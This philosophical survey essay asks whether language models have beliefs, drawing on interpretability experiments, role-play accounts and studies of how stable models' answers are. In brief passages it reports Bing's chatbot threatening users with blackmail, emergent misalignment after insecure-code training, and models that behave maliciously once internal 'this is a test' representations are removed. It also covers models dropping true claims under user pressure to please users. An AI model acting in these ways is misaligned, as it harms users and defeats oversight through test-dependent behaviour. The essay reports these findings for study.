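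The proposal updates a problem that David Lewis posed in 1974. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. With people this is only a thought experiment, because nobody has that much information about a brain. Researchers can record nearly everything that happens inside a language model, but they lack a theory for inferring its attitudes from those facts. Chalmers expects such a theory to cover both what information a state carries and how the system uses it.

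No log could list every belief, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements or the most significant attitudes. He associates active attitudes with a neural network's activations and associates long-term beliefs, such as those people keep while asleep, with its weights.

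He finds that current methods each supply only part of what a log would need. Probes can test specific propositions, but researchers usually have to know whether a proposition is true before they can train a probe for it. Sparse autoencoders can reveal millions of features without anyone specifying them first, but these are mostly concepts such as *Australia* and *hot*. A log would also have to show whether the model had combined them into "Australia is hot". A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences, but it can leave out important steps or be wrong about why the model gave an answer.

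Chalmers describes a 2024 method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues that makes some progress on combining concepts. If a text mentions several people and countries, one probe finds the names, another finds the countries, and a third matches them. The method can then recover, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. This doesn't show that the model believes it, because if the text is a short story, the model could represent where Greg lives without taking him to exist.

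Chalmers argues that researchers could log a model's beliefs and desires even if models have no minds, by using broader notions on which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. Such a log might help people predict what a system will do. But if these notions apply to a thermostat, even a complete log wouldn't establish whether a chatbot has beliefs in the sense that people do. Chalmers treats that as a separate question, and thinks disputes about it will be partly verbal because "belief" could mean several things.

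### Representations a model can put into words

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal representations that a model could report in words if the occasion arose. A shorter Anthropic article, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), introduces the idea by contrasting a plan to go shopping, which people can describe and control, with the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

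For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations affects the model's final activations, both at the same point in the text and later:

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

They averaged over a thousand prompts, which helps to separate what the model could output from what it happens to be about to output. They used J to derive a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. For instance, when the activations lie strongly in the direction for *spider*, the model is in a state that tends to make it output "spider" now or later.

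The most relevant experiments tested how a model uses these representations. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented *spider* without writing it, then answered 8. When the researchers replaced *spider* with *ant* in its activations, the model answered 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, replacing that step changed the answer as predicted 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Replacing the step took effect in earlier layers than replacing the answer did, so the switch to *ant* didn't work just by inserting the number 6 as well.

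The model could use the same representation to answer different kinds of question. Replacing its representation of *France* with that of *China* changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements made the expected answer the model's top answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement.

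These results bear on the standard of use because they show one representation affecting several inferences, as a belief should. They also give another reason for caution about probes, which could read a concept accurately from a part of the activations that contributes little to the model's reasoning. The researchers used ordinary activations to build a representation of each unstated step, then separated the part that lay in the reportable directions. That part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but swapping it changed 61 percent of the answers as predicted, compared with 28 percent for the much larger remainder.

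Other results make it harder to say what the model believes. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced *Spanish* with *French* in its activations. When asked to name a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The information that guided its writing evidently didn't depend on the representation that guided its answers. Similarly, a fast typist may be unable to say where the letters are on a keyboard. A test that relied only on what a model can report would miss information that guides its other behaviour.

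A reportable concept is also much less than a belief. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, *orange* appeared among its representations, but it didn't have to believe anything about oranges. The method also identifies only single tokens, so it can detect *spider* without detecting the proposition that the animal in question is a spider. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared, and removing these representations sometimes led the model to behave maliciously when it hadn't before. This looks more like the model acting on a belief that the situation is only a test. But the word "fake" alone doesn't show what the model takes to be fake, or how confident it is.

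To test for belief more directly, researchers would have to change the model's attitude to a claim without changing the claim. They could give a model a novel in which Australia's parliament has moved to Sydney, then ask it where to send a letter to a member of parliament. It should answer Canberra. If they found the state that marks the move as fictional and changed it to mark the move as fact, the model should answer Sydney, and should also change its advice about where to stay when visiting parliament. Replacing *spider* with *ant* changes which animal the model is reasoning about, so it doesn't settle whether the model has beliefs. Marks and Tegmark's intervention came closer because it targeted the state that marks statements as true, but they checked only whether it changed the model's verdicts on the truth of statements, and a belief should influence much more than those verdicts.

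## Whether the beliefs are stable, and what holds them

Suppose researchers found a state in a chatbot that marks Canberra as Australia's real capital and affects everything the chatbot writes about parliament. We might still hesitate to call it a belief if slightly rewording a prompt made the chatbot treat Sydney as the capital. Goldstein and Levinstein call such instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. If a model behaves very differently from one prompt to the next, no single set of beliefs and desires will explain what it does. The problem also affects representationalism, because a state that guides behaviour only under certain wordings may not play the causal role of a belief.

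### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an actor. Before a conversation starts, the developer typically supplies a hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and may include sample dialogue. The model continues the text as that character plausibly would. Each user message adds to the description and can override parts of it, so a user can lead the model into a different role without meaning to. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail and claimed to be in love with one. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the training text contains many rejected lovers and rogue machines for a model to imitate.

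Shanahan and colleagues think a model is more like an improviser who hasn't settled on a part than an actor in a scripted play. Suppose a chatbot playing twenty questions has to think of an object and answer a user's yes-or-no questions. At the end, it says the object was a teapot. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a kettle instead, which fits the earlier answers equally well. So the chatbot never picked an object at the start. Similarly, they suggest, a model keeps many possible characters open, and the conversation gradually rules some of them out.

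Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the characters a chatbot plays from the system that produces them. On their account, a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the system has none of its own, so it is "role-play all the way down". Suppose a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues would say that it is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018, when France won, and not that it believes this.

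This explains why chatbots change character so easily, but it is less convincing as a reason to deny that they have beliefs. An actor who plays a doctor without a script and consistently gives correct diagnoses must know some medicine. A model can play a knowledgeable assistant well only if it has a lot of information about the world, and we can ask whether the states that carry this information work as beliefs. The twenty questions example also depends on the conversation leaving the answer open. If the user asks for the capital of France and regenerates the reply a hundred times, the answer will almost certainly be Paris each time.

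Shanahan and colleagues focus on base models, which have not been through posttraining. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a more recent view, on which posttraining shapes the persona of a helpful assistant and the model predicts that persona's behaviour by default. The paper also describes emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it behave malevolently in conversations unrelated to code. This suggests that a model can have a usual persona, which further training can change, rather than starting each conversation without a settled role.

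### Separate agents or one hidden goal

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to defend the claim that models have beliefs against the objection. One is to treat each conversation as a separate agent. If a user asks for poetry on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. The model behaves differently on the two days, but the beliefs and desires of each day's agent can still explain what it does.

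This reply works only if an agent stays much the same within its conversation. If we introduced a new agent whenever the behaviour changed, nothing could count as instability. The reply also makes the agents short-lived. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss coding agents, which break a large task into steps, test their code and change their plans when a test fails. It seems natural to say that such an agent believes an error is in a certain file and wants to fix it, though its goal comes from the user's prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein note that current agents start each session without memories of the last, so they don't build up beliefs over time as people do.

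The other defence is that a model's answers vary because it has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. If a chatbot tells some users what they want to hear, the variation is evidence that it is lying, not that it lacks beliefs. This hypothesis predicts that answers will shift towards what each user seems to want, but won't change with wording that reveals nothing about the user's wishes. Without such a prediction, a hidden goal could explain away any inconsistency. Smith and colleagues point out that it is also unclear whether a model is deceiving anyone when a prompt leads it to play a deceptive character.

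### One number behind sixteen answers

Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how stable models' outputs are across prompts. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder study this stability for degrees of belief.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30 percent chance of kidney disease. We would expect her to say the disease is fairly unlikely, to test the patient if the rule is to test anyone whose chance is above 20 percent, and to turn down a bet that is worth taking only if the chance is above 33 percent. We can predict all these responses from a single number. Smolin and Wilder treat a model's degree of belief, z, as a hidden number between 0 and 1, and check whether it predicts the model's responses in the same way.

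The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the model read a patient's profile from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two groups would have the higher average result.

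For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked the model for 16 kinds of output. Three were estimates of probability, given as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve were decisions with stated stakes, in three framings with four levels each. For example, these instructions should all lead to the same choice:

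- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 percent.
- Decide whether to take a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen the patient, given that missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy person.

Someone who wants the best average result should take the bet if its expected gain, 4p, is larger than its expected loss, 1 − p, which happens when p is above 20 percent. The same calculation applies to the costs of screening.

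For decisions between two options, Smolin and Wilder assume that z affects the model's choice as follows:

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β · logit(z)

Here a = 1 means the model takes the action, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The number β must be positive, so that a stronger belief makes the action more likely. It sets how sharply the model's behaviour changes around a threshold, and α and β together determine where the threshold is.

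In an invented example with α = −1.39 and β = 2, the model's odds of acting are about a quarter of the square of the odds that z represents. If z is 2/3, it represents odds of 2 to 1. A quarter of 2² is 1, so the model is equally likely to act or not, and 2/3 is its threshold. If z is 0.8, it represents odds of 4 to 1. A quarter of 4² is 4, so the model's odds of acting are also 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

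The table compares this model with two others that have the same threshold but different values of β, with α adjusted to match.

| Degree of belief z | Chance of acting if β = 0.5 | If β = 2 | If β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.999 |

When β is 0.5, the model's belief has little effect on what it does, but when β is 10, the model almost always acts if its belief is above the threshold and almost never acts if it is below.

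Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each question from part of the data. For new cases, they inferred z from a model's probability estimates and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the estimates.

They tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked responses correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the responses. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their chance of acting rose only weakly and noisily with z. Stronger models came closer to acting whenever z passed a threshold. Adding a second hidden number barely changed the predictions, so one degree of belief per case captured about as much as two.

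A harder test was to predict a model's choices in a framing that the observer had never seen it respond to. For this, Smolin and Wilder used the same α and β for every framing and added the threshold τ that each instruction implies:

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

In the kidney example above, τ is 20 percent. The researchers estimated α and β from two of the framings and predicted choices in the third. They also predicted choices in an unseen domain, and in an unseen framing and domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked choices almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy was considerably lower than in the original test.

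Weaker models also responded differently to framings that should have been equivalent. They often needed a higher degree of belief to take a bet than to act when the same threshold was stated directly. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest model. For the best models, the answer to a single request for a numerical probability had over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers.

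### What a good prediction leaves open

These results weaken the objection from instability as far as it concerns wording. Each of the 16 questions was a separate prompt, so a model couldn't make its answers consistent by looking back at earlier ones. Capable models still answered much as if they had the same degree of belief each time.

But the prompts told the models to reason before answering, so a model could write down a probability estimate and apply the stated rule to it. The estimates would still have to be fairly stable, but the written steps could make the decisions look more closely connected to a belief than they would be without those steps. Smolin and Wilder also excluded cases in which a model failed to give 16 readable answers. This removed 37 percent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, so the study may make some weaker models look more orderly than they are.

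Another limit is that a hospital's risk calculator could pass the kidney test perfectly. Suppose it computes the probability of kidney disease from a patient's age and blood pressure and compares the result with whatever threshold a doctor enters. It would pass because a single number determines all its answers, but few people would say it believes the patient is ill. Capable models have a better claim to beliefs, since the same model can also judge Werewolf players and experiments. Smolin and Wilder still accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and deny that the models have beliefs. They argue only that attributing beliefs is useful for predicting what capable models do.

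The study also reveals little about desires, because most of the instructions specified the model's goal. Smolin and Wilder did not ask the models to play different characters or try to argue them out of their answers, so the study doesn't show whether the degrees of belief would remain stable in either case.

### Commitments under pressure

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) uses "core belief" to mean a belief that many other beliefs depend on. Someone who learns that a friend has moved to another city only has to update an address, but someone who gave up 2 + 2 = 4 would have to rethink all counting and measuring. Sokol and colleagues expect people to protect core beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them, and they argued with models to test whether models do the same.

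They chose five propositions: that the Earth is round, that the Apollo Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that 2 + 2 = 4, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain, which they regard as the least central of the five. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They held five conversations with each model about each proposition, using social pressure and general scepticism but offering no evidence against the propositions themselves. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement, but not if it admitted that it could not be certain and kept affirming the truth.

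The October models firmly rejected the falsehoods at first, but all of them gave way, typically after three to eight turns. Some of the February models held out longer and resisted pressure that had worked on their predecessors. They pointed out contradictions in the user's demands, and sometimes refused to continue with the task rather than give up the proposition. Still, each model gave way in at least one conversation. Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that the tested propositions were not core beliefs for these models, but they don't claim that the models have no core beliefs.

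The study doesn't show how often models give way, because it counted a model as giving way if it did so in even one of five conversations. Its main results also don't separate endorsing a falsehood from suspending judgement. Sokol and colleagues had no human comparison group, used only one proposition per subject, and worked only in English. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of its procedure. In one, conversations stopped as soon as a model gave way, and in the other, they always continued for 20 turns.

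They acknowledge that a model might give way because it is accommodating the user, following instructions or reasoning from a supposition. People do this too. A philosophy student may admit in a seminar that she can't prove she has hands, then use them to pick up her bag. One could test whether a model had really stopped believing that 2 + 2 = 4 by asking it later in the same conversation to add up a restaurant bill. If it added correctly, what it said about arithmetic would have changed more than how it did arithmetic. Sokol and colleagues report that GPT-4o went on to describe how the world looks if the Earth is flat, but they note that it could have been working out what would follow from a supposition.

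The reversals are a problem for the proposal that each conversation is a separate agent with stable beliefs, because they happened within conversations. They fit better with the hypothesis that models say what pleases the user. The newer models' greater resistance suggests that developers can reduce this instability, though the study can't show how they did so or whether the improvement would extend to new kinds of pressure.

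### Being able to change one's mind

A belief that never changed would also be strange. In 2018 the philosopher Grace Helton argued that people can have a belief only if they are able to revise it. Goldstein and Levinstein summarise her argument roughly as follows:

1. You believe something only if you ought to change your mind when you get strong evidence against it.
2. You ought to do something only if you are able to.
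3. So you believe something only if you are able to change your mind when you get strong evidence against it.

The argument seems to count against language models, because a model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. If a model can learn only by changing its weights, it can't revise anything during a conversation.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models also learn from their prompts. For example, a model may do better at naming Marie Curie's nationality if the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's. They cite a 2021 study in which GPT-2 improved when given more examples, much as an ideal reasoner would when working out what the examples had in common.

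The nationality example is weak evidence of a change of belief, because the added names may only show the model what kind of answer the user wants. A better example is the model that calls France the World Cup champions. If a user shows it a report of the 2022 final, it can answer "Argentina" for the rest of the conversation and take the result into account when asked about the players, which looks much more like changing its mind. It will say "France" again in a new conversation, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that people forget things too.

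They suggest that Helton's condition might apply differently to active (occurrent) beliefs and long-term (dispositional) ones. Like Chalmers, they associate occurrent beliefs with a model's activations and dispositional beliefs with its weights. Activations can respond to evidence during a conversation but weights can't, so by Helton's condition a model might have occurrent beliefs without dispositional ones.

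Developers can update the weights with further training, but it is doubtful whether this meets the condition. If a surgeon could replace someone's opinions while she slept, that wouldn't show that she could change her own mind. The case would be stronger if training worked by giving the model evidence it could assess, but developers can also train models to accept falsehoods, as the experiments with implanted claims showed.

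Helton's condition and the idea of core beliefs are compatible, since a believer should give up a claim when given good evidence against it but not when flattered. Sokol and colleagues tested only whether models keep their commitments when given no relevant evidence. A fuller test would also give the same models strong evidence against something they had affirmed. A model that changed its answer only in response to the evidence would be a much stronger candidate for having beliefs than one that always changed its answer or never did.

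### Model, conversation or persona

If the model's answer changes from "France" to "Argentina", it isn't obvious which entity has changed its mind. The weights are the same, and another user may be getting the answer that France are the champions at the same moment. Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates for what holds a model's mental states, assuming it has any.

One candidate for what holds the beliefs is the trained model, the abstract pattern that its design and weights specify. Beckmann and Butlin report three objections from Chalmers: a trained model need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree with the last objection. In a 2025 paper, they look for an entity whose behaviour we can predict by attributing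 to it a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary.

The hardware is no better a candidate for what holds the beliefs. A company may process one message of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, so no single machine takes part in the whole exchange. One chip may also process several conversations at once.

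These problems favour identifying the believer with what Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. But some services switch between models during a conversation, for example by sending a difficult question to a model that reasons for longer. If the believer is a virtual instance, each switch replaces the believer with a different one. Chalmers avoids this by identifying the believer with a thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

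In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the things we talk to as at least "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", each tied to the memory of one conversation. He compares them with the office workers in the television series *Severance*, whose memories of work and home are completely separate. On this view, two users who ask the same chatbot about the World Cup are talking to two quasi-agents, and one may have heard about Argentina when the other has not.

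Jonathan Birch has argued that nothing persists through a conversation with a language model the way a person does. A model processes text one token at a time, and he thinks only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step with the next. He considers that connection too weak to replace the memories, beliefs and character that connect a person today with the same person tomorrow.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks attention, which lets each step also use numbers that the model stored while processing earlier tokens. They calculate that in Llama 3 70B, 100 earlier tokens provide 64,000 such connections to the next token (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. They think this makes virtual instances better candidates than threads, even when a service changes models. A different model generally can't use the stored numbers and has to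 process the transcript for itself.

This shows that the steps of a conversation have many more causal connections than the transcript alone suggests. But a program could delete the stored numbers and have the same model recompute them from the transcript, so they contain nothing that the transcript and the weights don't already determine. This gives Birch a partial answer. Nobody could recover a person's memories, by contrast, from a record of what she had said.

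Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's estimates depend on the particular conversation. They took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, each write five separate pieces of reasoning about every case. They then asked the model for a probability five times after each piece, starting again from that reasoning each time. About half of the variation in answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written.

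They also used a model's answers after one piece of reasoning to predict its answers after another. The predictions were usually better than chance, so separate conversations with a model have something in common. But predictions were generally more accurate when both sets of answers came after the same reasoning, sometimes by a large margin. This suggests that some of what we might call a model's beliefs belong to the trained model and that others develop during a conversation. For example, a chatbot gets its information about Canberra mostly from training and can use it in every conversation, but it may have the name of a user's dog in only one.

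The test has limits as a way of choosing between the candidates. Half of the variation could be small if a model's answers about a case were all similar. The shared reasoning is also just text, and a different model might give similar answers after reading it, which researchers could check. If the second model's answers clustered around the same values, this would suggest that the estimate can pass between models with the text, as we would expect on the thread view.

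Beckmann and Butlin also propose two candidates for the believer that depend on personas. The instance-persona is a persona within one conversation, and the model-persona is one that the same model can take on in many conversations. Researchers have found directions in a model's activations, called persona vectors, that correspond to character traits and help to explain why a persona can reappear in unrelated conversations. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a flat-Earther for ten minutes and then return to normal. If the believer is the instance, it only pretended to think that the Earth is flat, but if the believer is a persona, the flat-Earther might have been a second believer that existed for ten minutes.

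The model-persona view fits beliefs that a chatbot's usual persona expresses to everyone, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. It fits a belief about the name of the user's dog less well, because the same persona lacks that belief in other conversations. Beckmann and Butlin allow that no single candidate may be clearly right. Smolin and Wilder didn't vary the persona, but others could extend their test by having a model play two characters in each of several conversations and asking both characters for the same estimates. The persona views would gain support if a character's answers in one conversation predicted its answers in other conversations better than they predicted the other character's answers in the same conversation.
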